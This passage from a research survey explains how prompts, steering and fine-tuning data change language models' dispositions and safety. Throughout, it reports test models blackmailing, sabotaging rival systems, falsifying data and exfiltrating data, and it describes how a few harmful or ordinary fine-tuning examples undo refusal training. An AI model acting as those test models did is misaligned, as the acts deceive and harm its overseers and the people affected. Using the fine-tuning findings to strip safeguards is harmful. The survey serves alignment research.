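The number of examples needed varies by disposition and model. Narcissism took more examples than the other traits in Llama 3.1 8B, and reversing the labels in a sentiment task took many more. Llama 3.1 70B began to match the characters after a few examples, much sooner than the smaller models. Conduct can change just as quickly. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) found that under some instructions, three or fewer harmful acts in an agent's record raised unsafe choices in several leading models from 0% to over 90%. Smaller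 models from the same developers changed far less.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' activations associated with the default assistant character, and calls a model's position along it "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting can move a model away from the assistant end, but so can certain kinds of ordinary conversation, even if the operator doesn't intend it. A prompt that produces the right character in the first exchange may therefore need testing in long conversations too.

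In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, steering acts like a change in the prior. A steering vector that adds 2 to the log-odds would reduce the number of examples needed in the simple case from 14 to about 10. But prompting and steering are not always interchangeable. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a safety study of models with assigned personas, reports that a persona's danger ranking can reverse when researchers switch from prompting to steering. A safety test of a prompted persona is therefore weak evidence about the same persona produced by steering.

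### The same material in a prompt and in training

Researchers can learn what training adds by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original model given examples from the same dataset in its prompt. Graham and colleagues wrote 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers that leaned right, and a matching set that leaned left. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on each set for four passes. They also gave the original model five randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs in its system prompt, and averaged the results over five such draws.

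On new economics questions, the five examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other topics, such as criminal justice and the environment, the fine-tuned models shifted further, and the right-leaning prompt had little effect on most of these topics. The difference was clearest in extreme answers. On open questions about social groups, 28% of answers from the model trained on right-leaning economics were extreme, compared with none from the original model. Graham and colleagues report in their ICML 2026 workshop poster that examples in the prompt shifted answers in the same direction as fine-tuning but by less, and were not enough to induce extreme answers.

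Researchers have recommended prompting as a way to preview the effects of fine-tuning with little compute. This works better for finding a side effect than for ruling one out. When examples in the prompt shifted the model on a topic, fine-tuning usually shifted it further in the same direction, but fine-tuning sometimes also caused a substantial shift on topics where prompting had caused none.

The prompt in this comparison contained only five examples, while training presented 200 examples four times each. The evidence formula could therefore explain the pattern even if training has no special property. Five examples worth 0.5 each add 2.5 to the log-odds, which would change the model's behaviour a lot on a topic where it is nearly undecided but very little where it strongly favours its default. A prompt with all 200 examples would be a fairer test of whether training itself makes the shift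 spread further.

Graham and colleagues found that putting examples of insecure code in the prompt did not produce emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that appears after fine-tuning on such code. They consider this consistent with the idea that prompting cannot override safety training, but a handful of code samples may be too little evidence of a malicious character.

In another comparison, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to claim that it was conscious showed a set of related preferences at an average rate of 31.5%. A few examples in the prompt gave a similar rate, 27.4%, but a prompt that assigned the persona directly gave 82.3%. The examples therefore predicted the effect of training well. A direct description is a poor guide to the effect of a particular dataset because it can produce a much larger shift than training does.

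Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, matched the material more closely and got the opposite ranking, though they studied facts rather than dispositions. In one test, they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash statements about fictional celebrities that always put the name before the description, then asked it to name the celebrity from the description alone. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, its accuracy was near zero, because it tended to choose names that had been answers in training. Prompting also beat fine-tuning on logical inferences from made-up facts, although it helped little when the model had to deduce everything about a category from a single fact.

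The two studies are compatible because they measure different kinds of generalisation. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model could draw a correct conclusion from information it had received, which is easier when the information is in the prompt. Graham and colleagues tested whether a model showed a slant on subjects that didn't call for it. A developer who wants a model to apply a written policy flexibly has some reason to keep the policy in the prompt, while one who wants a trait to appear without a reminder has more reason to train it.

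Lampinen and colleagues also combined the two methods. They had a model draw inferences from material in its prompt, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then matched prompting in many tests and sometimes outperformed it.

### Decisions that resist an operator

Some decisions stay the same even when an operator has a legitimate reason to change them. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) studied this in content moderation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to allow or remove 500 medical claims and 500 texts from a hate speech dataset, first without any policy and then with a more permissive or more restrictive policy in the system prompt. They counted how many of the items a model had removed were still removed under the permissive policy, and how many of those it had allowed were still allowed under the restrictive one.

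Between 20% and 49% of decisions stayed the same under the permissive policies, and between 33% and 90% under the restrictive ones. The 90% figure was for Llama on medical claims. In most conditions the models assigned a high probability to the decisions they kept, so a slightly firmer prompt would not obviously have changed them.

These percentages probably overstate the resistance, because Barreto and colleagues treat every earlier decision as conflicting with the new policy. The restrictive medical policy permits claims with mainstream scientific support, so a model that continues to allow such a claim is following the policy, but they count it as a failure. The permissive policy has the same problem in reverse, since it still requires removing claims that contradict the scientific consensus.

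Fine-tuning with LoRA on roughly 500 to 1,500 labelled examples did not reliably help. The share of changed decisions rose in two of eight conditions and fell in the other six. In some of the medical conditions the researchers ran out of suitable examples, and they think the resulting imbalance biased at least one model against the policy it was supposed to learn.

These results have the same counting problem. Under the restrictive hate speech policy, Llama changed 48% of its decisions before fine-tuning and 21% after, but most of the decisions it left unchanged were about texts that were neither hateful nor offensive, which the policy gives no reason to remove. Among the texts the policy covers, the fine-tuned model changed 75% of its decisions on hate speech and 79% on offensive language, so it still failed to change between a fifth and a quarter of the decisions that the operator wanted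 to change.

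## How many fine-tuning examples are needed

Barreto and colleagues could not reliably change a model's moderation decisions with 500 to 1,500 examples, but other researchers report large shifts from 100 or fewer. The same number of examples can have very different effects depending on how the model answered before training.

### What one training step does

In SFT, each step makes the responses in the training data slightly more probable. The simplest case is a model that produces a single token. It gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities πᵢ that add up to 1. If token i has frequency pᵢ in the training data, the slope of the loss with respect to its logit is πᵢ − pᵢ, as *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives. A step that acted directly on the logits would change each one by

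−η(πᵢ − pᵢ)

where η is the learning rate, a setting that scales every step.

Suppose the model has only two options, answering and refusing, and every training example shows it answering. If the model currently answers with probability π, one gradient step with learning rate η raises the logit for answering by η(1−π) and lowers the logit for refusing by the same amount, so the log-odds of answering rise by 2η(1−π). This increase is 1.98η when the model answers 1% of the time, η at 50% and 0.02η at 99%. While the model rarely answers, each step therefore adds nearly the same amount to the log-odds, as the Bayesian picture of training predicts, but the increases shrink as the model answers more often.

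In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, so a step on one prompt x also changes the response to another prompt x′. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses an equation by Ren and Sutherland for this effect. In simplified form, the change in log-probabilities on x′ is proportional to

learning rate × similarity of x′ and x × remaining error on x

Two prompts are similar in this sense if changing the weights affects the model's outputs on both in related ways. This similarity may not match how alike the prompts look to a reader. The equation is an approximation for small steps and applies directly only to the first token of a response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the similarity term stays fairly stable during training, while the error term drives the change and sets its direction.

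Training on an example changes a model much more if the example contradicts the model's current behaviour than if the model would already have answered in the desired way, which leaves little error to correct. This is one reason why the number of examples alone is a poor predictor of how much a model's behaviour will change.

### Steps, passes and learning rate

Developers usually train on a batch of several examples at each step and average their effects. With N examples, E passes over the data (epochs) and B examples per batch, training takes about NE/B steps. Schreiber and Goldstein made one pass over 5,400 examples with a batch size of 128, which took 43 steps. A batch size of 4 would have taken 1,350. Averaging over more examples makes a step less noisy but not necessarily larger, so the extra steps could have changed the model much more unless the developer also lowered the learning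 rate.

Learning rate and number of steps can partly replace each other. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps moves the model's weights about as far in total, as long as the steps are small. For its longer runs, *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which presents a method for preventing emergent misalignment, replaced a learning rate that fell steadily from 7.5×10⁻⁵ to zero with a constant rate of half the starting value, so that the first pass through the data would have about the same total effect. Its method worked for one pass, but misalignment returned when training continued on the same data.

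Schreiber and Goldstein varied how strongly they trained models on the same data. Training GPT-4o with a learning-rate setting of 0.03× reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code by 76.5% and preserved 97.7% of performance on the coding task. The open models that became misaligned had, on average, learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became detectable.

Training loss may be a better common measure than any of these settings. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment generally rose as training loss fell, and the learning schedule made little further difference. A developer who reports only "5,400 examples" omits most of the information needed to reproduce the shift.

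### Early results with small datasets

The claim that a small dataset can change a model's behaviour dates back at least to GPT-3. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) describes 80 question-and-answer texts that expressed chosen values on topics such as violence, health and injustice. The texts totalled about 120 KB, roughly one part in 4.75 million of GPT-3's training data. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on them, and trained control models on texts of similar size and style. Human raters found that the values-trained models stayed closest to the intended positions, and the effect grew with model size.

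OpenAI concluded from this that larger models would need fewer examples. But the comparison varied model size, not dataset size, so it supports that conclusion only indirectly. The test was also small, with 40 prompts and 120 answers for each model size, and OpenAI had used evaluation results to revise the dataset. OpenAI left open how well the new behaviour would hold up with real users' prompts.

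Two years later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 curated examples, about 750,000 tokens in total. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and tended to prefer its answers to those of a similar model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In experiments with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as much data from one source did not improve the answers, but using training examples with more varied prompts or better responses did.

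LIMA received more training than its number of examples suggests. Zhou and colleagues trained it in batches of 32 and chose a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data. That is roughly 160 to 310 steps, several times as many as Schreiber and Goldstein's models took on 5,400 examples. Zhou and colleagues had to choose the checkpoint by examining answers to 50 development prompts, because loss on held-out text rose while the answers improved.

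Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is less robust than commercial products.

Later work partly supports this. Schreiber and Goldstein also found larger shifts in larger models (the correlation with size was 0.67), although the shifts they measured were harmful. Raghavendra and colleagues found that 1,000 examples of maths or multi-step reasoning gave much better results on those tasks than LIMA's 1,000 examples. A thousand good general answers can teach a model to respond like an assistant, but they are an inefficient way to teach a particular skill.

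Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on about ten harmful examples undid the refusal training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is the smallest well-known number of examples reported to change a disposition.

### Refusals lost through harmless training

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions weakened safeguards, though to a lesser extent. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies found severe damage from as few as 100 examples. Its own experiments show that the result depends heavily on which examples a developer happens to use.

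In one study, researchers scored examples from Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, for the risk that training on them would weaken a model's safeguards. They then trained copies of Qwen3 8B on five sets of 1,000 examples, ranked from highest to lowest predicted risk. The copy trained on the riskiest set gave unsafe responses to 71.27% of harmful requests, and the copies trained on the other four sets did so for 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27% and 2.55%. The highest and lowest rates differ by 4.6 in log-odds, even though the number of examples and the training settings were the same. Scores computed with the 8B model also predicted risk for a 32B version, where the rates ran from 28.91% down to 2.00%, so a developer could screen data with a small model before training a large one.

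These copies were trained for ten passes in batches of 8, or 1,250 steps. A developer who makes one pass over 1,000 examples trains about a tenth as much and should expect less damage.

The damage can also appear late. When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights at first moved quickly in a harmful direction, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, while the score dropped below 1. A developer who checked the model early in training could have found little wrong with it. However, Llama 3.1 8B's safety declined more evenly on another dataset.

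*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why some harmless training data weakens a model's refusals more than other harmless data. Ordinary examples had only a modest effect in its experiments. The loss of refusals depended on how strongly the training answers contradicted the model's initial tendency to refuse, and on whether the resulting change generalised beyond the training prompts. These two conditions resemble the error and similarity terms in Ren and Sutherland's equation. The equation also fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers weakened its safeguards much less, since such answers leave little error to correct.

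Learning rate also matters. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven ordinary tasks, including maths, coding and translation. Raising the learning rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to 2×10⁻⁴ substantially increased the loss of safety in all three models on most tasks. It also generally improved task performance, so a developer who tunes only for performance has a reason to choose the rate that reduces safety more.

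### How many safety examples prevent the loss

Developers can protect a model by mixing safety examples into the task data. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 safety examples in total. They chose these from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, either at random or with their own selection method. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe responses to harmful requests, averaged over the seven tasks.

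| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task examples only | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| With random BeaverTails examples | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| With selected BeaverTails examples | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| With random Aegis examples | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| With selected Aegis examples | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

About a hundred examples were enough to make the models much safer or much less safe. Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy data. Their method selects requests where the model's own response is furthest from the refusal in the dataset, as measured in the model's activations. A simpler experiment, in which every safety example had the same refusal as its answer, supports the idea behind this method. Training on requests that the model had previously answered unsafely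 gave better protection than training on requests it already refused.

The comparison with random examples probably makes the selection method look better than it is. The method selects only from refusals of harmful requests, whereas a random sample can include other material. Another method that also used only refusals, spread evenly over categories of harm, lowered Llama 3's rate to 27.9% with BeaverTails and 6.0% with Aegis. So with BeaverTails, about two thirds of the improvement over random examples could come from using only refusals.

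In tests with maths training, models that became safer generally also refused more harmless requests. Adding more safety examples sometimes increased the rate of unsafe responses.

### The share of bad data

What share of a dataset can be bad is a different question from how many bad examples it takes to change a model. In the formula for a single token, the slope, πᵢ − pᵢ, reaches zero when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a quarter of the answers to a prompt are bad, training therefore pulls the model towards giving bad answers a quarter of the time, and the number of steps determines how close it gets. The formula doesn't predict how such a mixture affects other prompts, so that has to be measured experimentally.

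In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about code, finance, health or law. Each dataset had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were incorrect. Finance, health and law had separate datasets for obvious and subtle errors, while code had only obvious ones. They trained for one pass over the data in batches of 4 (1,500 steps) and repeated each run with three seeds.

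They then asked the finance models questions that were not directly related to finance. With 90% incorrect data, 22.5% of answers were harmful if the errors were obvious and 38.9% if they were subtle. With 75% incorrect data, the rates were 9.5% for obvious errors and 5.0% for subtle ones, and with 50% or less they were zero. The threshold for finance therefore lies between 50% and 75%. The code models gave no harmful answers at any share of incorrect data.

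Competence declined more gradually. The share of poor or dangerous answers to coding questions was 3% when 10% of the data was incorrect, 10% when half was incorrect, and 49% when 90% was incorrect. A developer who tested only for harmful conduct would have missed this decline.

These thresholds are a weak basis for deciding how much bad data is acceptable. Ouyang and colleagues describe the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data inconsistently. They call it a dramatic loss of performance in their abstract, insignificant in their results, and a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned output in their discussion. Their result for 100% correct data comes from the original GPT-4o, not from a control model trained on 6,000 correct answers. Their table of harmful conduct for health has exactly the same figures as the one for finance, so it can't confirm the threshold in a second domain.

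Because every dataset was the same size, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the proportion of incorrect examples from the effect of their number. Raising the proportion from 10% to 90% raised the number from 600 to 5,400. Separating the two effects would require one test that adds correct examples while keeping the number of incorrect ones fixed, and another that changes the dataset's size while keeping the proportion fixed.

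A rate of zero may also result from the choice of questions. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on insecure code looked almost unchanged until the prompt resembled its training data. Ouyang and colleagues' finance models might have shown a lower threshold if tested the same way.

### Whether small numbers mean shallow dispositions

A handful of examples can undo refusal training, which may mean that refusal is only a thin layer over what a model learned in pretraining. The same inference is less plausible for dispositions in general. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work indicating that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a response. The model can already write a helpful answer, so training only has to change whether the response opens with a refusal or with the start of an answer. The usual tests make harmful requests directly, so they measure exactly this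 difference.

If this explanation is right, a few examples should also be enough to strengthen refusals, and some evidence supports this. On one benchmark, the original Mistral model gave unsafe responses to 65.5% of harmful requests. After training that included 100 selected safety examples from Aegis, the rate was 3.0%, a shift of 4.1 in log-odds. This counts against the elastic view, on which moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour should be harder than letting it return. However, a model that refused every request would score 0% on this benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from indiscriminate refusal.

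Small datasets can add other traits too, provided that the base model can already produce the behaviour. OpenAI's 80 texts gave GPT-3 a set of views, and LIMA's examples gave a base model the manner of an assistant. Adding just 30 sample dialogues to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent responses in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%. But most of these tests were close to the training material. Of the 50 answers that Zhou and colleagues first analysed, 43 were to prompts whose format somewhat resembled one in the training data. LIMA failed on 12% of those 50 prompts and on 20% of a set of 20 with unfamiliar formats (the other seven plus 13 new ones), but there were too few prompts for this difference to be reliable.

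Changing behaviour in unfamiliar situations is harder, because a training step on one prompt has little effect on prompts the model processes very differently. Training on Schreiber and Goldstein's 5,400 examples of insecure code consistently worsened general behaviour in only 2 of 12 open models. That change was a side effect, so it is weak evidence about how many examples a deliberate attempt would need. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately tried to reduce Sonnet 4's misconduct, but training on roughly 10,000 transcripts reduced it only modestly. Their much smaller set of ethical advice conversations worked far better, so the poor result was at least partly due to the content of the transcripts.

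## What the examples should contain

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on roughly 10,000 transcripts of good conduct lowered its misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate scenarios built like the misconduct tests, such as one with an opportunity to sabotage a competing AI. A language model then judged the responses, and the researchers kept only the transcripts in which the assistant passed up the opportunity to misbehave. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that scored responses in Anthropic's RL worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think that this model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations.

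### Reasons for declining

The researchers then generated new responses with an extra paragraph in the system prompt, which they deleted before training. The most effective version of this paragraph described an assistant that admits uncertainty, opposes deception, works openly within established rules, and argues against rules it finds unjust but leaves the final decision to humans. In the new transcripts, the assistant still declined every temptation but more often discussed its values while doing so. About 29 million tokens of this material lowered misconduct to about 3%, and 85 million tokens of the same kind lowered it to about 1%.

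The plain transcripts also contained reasons. In one, an assistant that assesses damaged ships rejects a suggestion to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks. In a transcript made with the added paragraph, an assistant considers altering performance data. It notes that this would be falsification, that the comparison with the other system is unfair, and that it should say so through proper channels. The second assistant reasons at greater length, but it also expresses particular values, such as openness and deference to human decisions, so part of the improvement may come from those values rather than the reasoning.

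Another paragraph told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Keeping it in the prompt during training, ahead of well-behaved responses, reduced misconduct further. Ren and Sutherland's equation suggests that this happens because a good response is less probable after a ruthless instruction, so training has more error to correct.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In the ethical advice data, the user has a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or weakening oversight. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to raise the share of the network that automated defences can affect without human approval from 10% to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to name a number. It asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests acting quickly on measures that are easy to reverse while keeping people in control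 of riskier ones. Unlike the tests, these conversations give the assistant no tools and no goal of its own to protect.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct afterwards | Shift in log-odds | Shift per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining temptations | 30 million | 15% | 0.47 | 0.016 |
| Declining, with more discussion of values | 29 million | about 3% | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | about 1% | 3.3 | 0.04 |
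| Ethical advice | 3 million | about 1% | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Per token, the advice shifted the log-odds about 70 times as much as the plain transcripts. That ratio probably overstates the advantage of the advice, because returns diminish. Going from 29 to 85 million tokens of the better transcripts added only 1.1 to the shift, so a sample of 3 million would probably have had more effect per token than the full set. Comparing the two datasets that reached the same rate is fairer, and gives the 28-fold difference that Kutasov and colleagues report. The shift of 3.3 is also uncertain, since it would be 2.6 if the true rate were 2% and 4.0 if it were 0.5%. The introduction to their article gives the rate as zero, although the article's experiments imply about 1%.

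To produce the advice, Claude divided Anthropic's constitution (the document that sets out Claude's intended character and values) into sections and invented a scenario for each. It drafted and revised the user's message, wrote a response under a system prompt that encouraged agreement with the constitution, and then rewrote the response with access to the relevant section.

Kutasov and colleagues left out two of these steps, one at a time. Without the revision of the user's messages, the rate of misconduct was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without the final rewriting of the responses, it was 19%, a shift of only 0.18 from the original model. Ethical conversations therefore had little effect as training data until Claude had rewritten its responses. This is surprising, since the first version of each response already came from a prompt that encouraged the right values. The experiment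 doesn't show which of the changes made in the rewriting were responsible.

### Training on something close to the test

On the older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, the model trained on advice also did better overall than the models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. A similar pattern appears in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios and its blackmail rate fell close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. These two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

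A likely explanation is that the test-like transcripts have too much in common with the tests. Both contain a goal in the system prompt, revealing emails and an opportunity for misconduct. A model can lower its test score by learning what to do when those features appear together. The advice conversations mostly lack these features, so any improvement has to come from a more general change, such as in how the model weighs a goal against a rule. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards).

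Anthropic created these datasets, trained the models and ran the tests itself. Most of what AI laboratories publish on this question is also self-reported, and outsiders can't retrain Sonnet 4 to check Anthropic's results. Experiments on small open models are a partial substitute.

### Stating the rule

In one such experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a copy of Qwen3 4B for ten passes on 150 maths problems, and it boxed only 10.3% of its answers outside maths. When they placed a sentence before every training solution in which the model says it always boxes its final answer, boxing outside maths rose to 94.5%, a shift of 5.0 in log-odds.

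This seems to work because the trained model writes the sentence and then tends to act consistently with it. When de la Fuente and Conmy excluded the boxed answers from the training loss, so that the model was never trained to produce them, it still boxed 97.4% of its answers. The sentence didn't have to come first either, since a related model boxed 95.6% of its answers in a version where the sentence appeared anywhere from first to fifth.

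An irrelevant sentence can produce part of this effect. When "This is one question from a larger set of problems" replaced the rule, the rate outside maths was 62.5%, even though the sentence has nothing to do with boxes. A sentence promising full effort gave 44.5%, and other neutral sentences gave between 21.5% and 24.7%. In log-odds, the most effective irrelevant sentence had an effect of 2.7, compared with 5.0 for the rule.

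De la Fuente and Conmy have no firm explanation, but they suspect that mentioning a set of problems may itself lead the model to format its answer. Another possibility is that a fixed opening makes an answer about gifts begin like the maths solutions, and the model then continues as it did in training. That would fit Dubiński and colleagues' finding that a hidden behaviour reappears when the prompt resembles the training data.

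The control weakens the claim that reasons are what matters, at least when the evidence compares bare demonstrations with demonstrations that include a reason, because that comparison can't separate the effect of the reason from the effect of extra text. But content still matters, since the rule increased the log-odds by 2.3 more than the best irrelevant sentence did. Extra text is also a poor explanation for Kutasov and colleagues' rewriting result, since the responses were full pieces of advice both before and after rewriting. However, they lack a control in which the rewriting adds material of similar length and quality that is unrelated to ethics.

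In an imitation of the Claude experiments, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5 4B on 2,500 pieces of advice on matters that affect animals, such as food and pest control. One version of the advice justified its recommendations by the animals' capacity to suffer, and a matched version gave practical justifications for the same recommendations. For example, both versions advise moving a harmless spider outdoors, one because the spider may have experiences that matter and the other because moving it avoids a mess. The model trained on the moral justifications expressed more concern for animals when it answered new questions, and it didn't bring animals into coding or science answers where they were irrelevant.

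So the justification carried over even though the recommended actions were the same. However, the judge scored how much concern for animals the answers showed, and the moral version of the training data was full of such concern, so the result doesn't establish that the model would recommend different actions. A parallel experiment on self-preservation is harder to interpret because its control responses still included arguments for keeping the AI running and left out only the AI's personal stake.

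### Who writes the responses

Developers often have a stronger model write the training responses, but this can weaken the trained model's other abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy had either GPT-4.1 or the student (the model to be trained) rewrite the same set of initial responses. GPT-4.1's rewrites produced stronger traits but lowered the student's score more on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The student scored about 73% before training, 67% to 69% after training on its own rewrites, and 57% to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5.

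The GPQA score fell more when the text was less probable under the student model. The writer's strength doesn't explain the loss, since rewrites by Qwen3.6 27B, a larger model from the student's own family, preserved the score about as well as the student's rewrites did. This makes sense if the same remaining error that lets an example change a disposition also pulls the model away from its usual way of reasoning. However, another test of general knowledge showed no clear difference between the two kinds of rewrite.

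The researchers then tried to avoid this drawback in a larger model, Qwen3 32B. They trained it on 9,963 responses in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less attached to its own interests. They measured misconduct as the average rate across two kinds of fictional scenario, one giving the model a chance to commit murder and the other a chance to exfiltrate data (move it out without permission).

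| Training data for Qwen3 32B | GPQA score | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's responses | 48% | about 2% |
| Qwen's own responses on the same philosophy | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's responses mixed with ordinary responses by Qwen | 69% | 4% |

The mixture included 2,956 of Qwen's own responses to ordinary prompts unrelated to the philosophy, which made up 23% of the examples. Adding them repaired most of the damage and weakened the disposition only slightly, with a shift in log-odds of about 2.9 instead of 3.5. Claude Sonnet's responses to the same prompts did not help, and the GPQA score in that run was only 39%. The benefit therefore came from the student's own writing and not from ordinary examples in general. Much of the original damage occurred because a model trained only on Claude's responses often never reached a final answer, and mixing in Qwen's responses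 largely fixed this.

Timing also matters, because adding Qwen's ordinary responses only after the other training restored the GPQA score but brought back most of the misconduct.

Claude's responses on impermanence also moved Qwen about seven times as far in log-odds as the plain temptation transcripts moved Sonnet 4, with almost the same number of examples. The models and tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the number of examples clearly explains little of the difference. Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the advice in Kutasov and colleagues' best dataset, which they then used to train Sonnet 4 itself, so their method may have avoided some of the damage caused by training on another model's writing.

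### Data that teach something else

A dataset can teach the wrong thing even if every statement in it is accurate and well-meant. One such failure is negation neglect (Mayne et al., 2026), which de la Fuente and Conmy summarise as models failing to learn the negations in their training data. If this happens with dispositions, a text stating that an assistant would never blackmail anyone might strengthen the link between assistants and blackmail. Describing what the assistant does instead is safer. Negation neglect is unlikely to be the main reason the plain temptation transcripts failed, because the better transcripts also discussed the misconduct the assistant rejected.

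In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), Engels and Nanda report that filtering out the SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. One reason to expect such filtering to work is that Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT together, and not to later stages such as RL.

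In one experiment, the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash was trained on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, the trained model used blackmail in a version of Anthropic's test and often doubted that the year was 2026. It did neither when trained on Olmo 3's original responses to the same prompts, which two other models had written.

The researchers next picked out 540 prompts where a response involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with Olmo 3's removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for the doubts about the year, using 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date.

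The Bayesian picture of training can explain this. Suppose the prior log-odds of blackmail are 0, Gemini's role-play responses add 6, the rest of its responses add 3, and Olmo 3's role-play responses subtract 6. Training on all of Gemini's responses gives log-odds of 9, or a blackmail rate above 99.9%. Deleting the role-play responses lowers the log-odds to 3, a rate of 95%, while replacing them with Olmo 3's lowers the log-odds to −3, a rate of 5%. These figures are invented and real training is messier, but replacement has the larger effect here because it adds evidence for a different character as well as removing the original evidence.

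Engels and Nanda don't know whether the remaining data carry mild versions of the trait or imply a character that would have it. They think Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to role-play, which resembles Kutasov and colleagues' view that Claude treated the scenario as a dramatic story. Loss of ability probably doesn't explain the drop in blackmail. The model trained on Olmo 3's responses noticed the chance to blackmail slightly less often, but it had the lowest rate of blackmail when it did notice.

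Google DeepMind presents these as preliminary results from an informal research update. If they hold up, a developer who finds bad responses in a dataset should rewrite them instead of just deleting them. In the Claude experiments, too, filtering out every transcript with misconduct helped much less than improving the responses.

### An automated search for remedies

No theory yet predicts which examples will work, so some researchers have automated the trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods, test them and build on the results. The agents worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of being truthful) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Most experiments used open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and allowed about 30 minutes of training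 per method. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

In a separate experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It could change only the training data, and it made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best dataset contained about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public sources. Training on this dataset closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect score in automated audits. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

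Anthropic says the dataset is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but does not specify the unit. The comparison favours the agent because the checkpoint had already received some supervised training with alignment data, so the 2,400 examples were only part of its alignment training. The agent also chose its dataset using the audit score it was trying to raise, while a company trains a released model for many other purposes. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a few thousand examples can greatly improve a large model's measured behaviour.

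Larger training sets rarely went with better results in the main experiments. The typical set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For seven of the ten faults, the size of the training set had almost no correlation with the score. Power seeking was the clearest exception: the worst tenth of methods used an average of 286 examples, and the best tenth used 530. Chen and colleagues caution that the methods also differed in other respects, so adding data to any one method might still help.

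The agents' methods shared some features with the better datasets from the other experiments. About three quarters used responses from the model being trained, partly because the rules prohibited copying from a stronger model. More than half used matched pairs, such as the same question with and without pressure from the user. These pairs show the model which difference should or shouldn't affect its answer.

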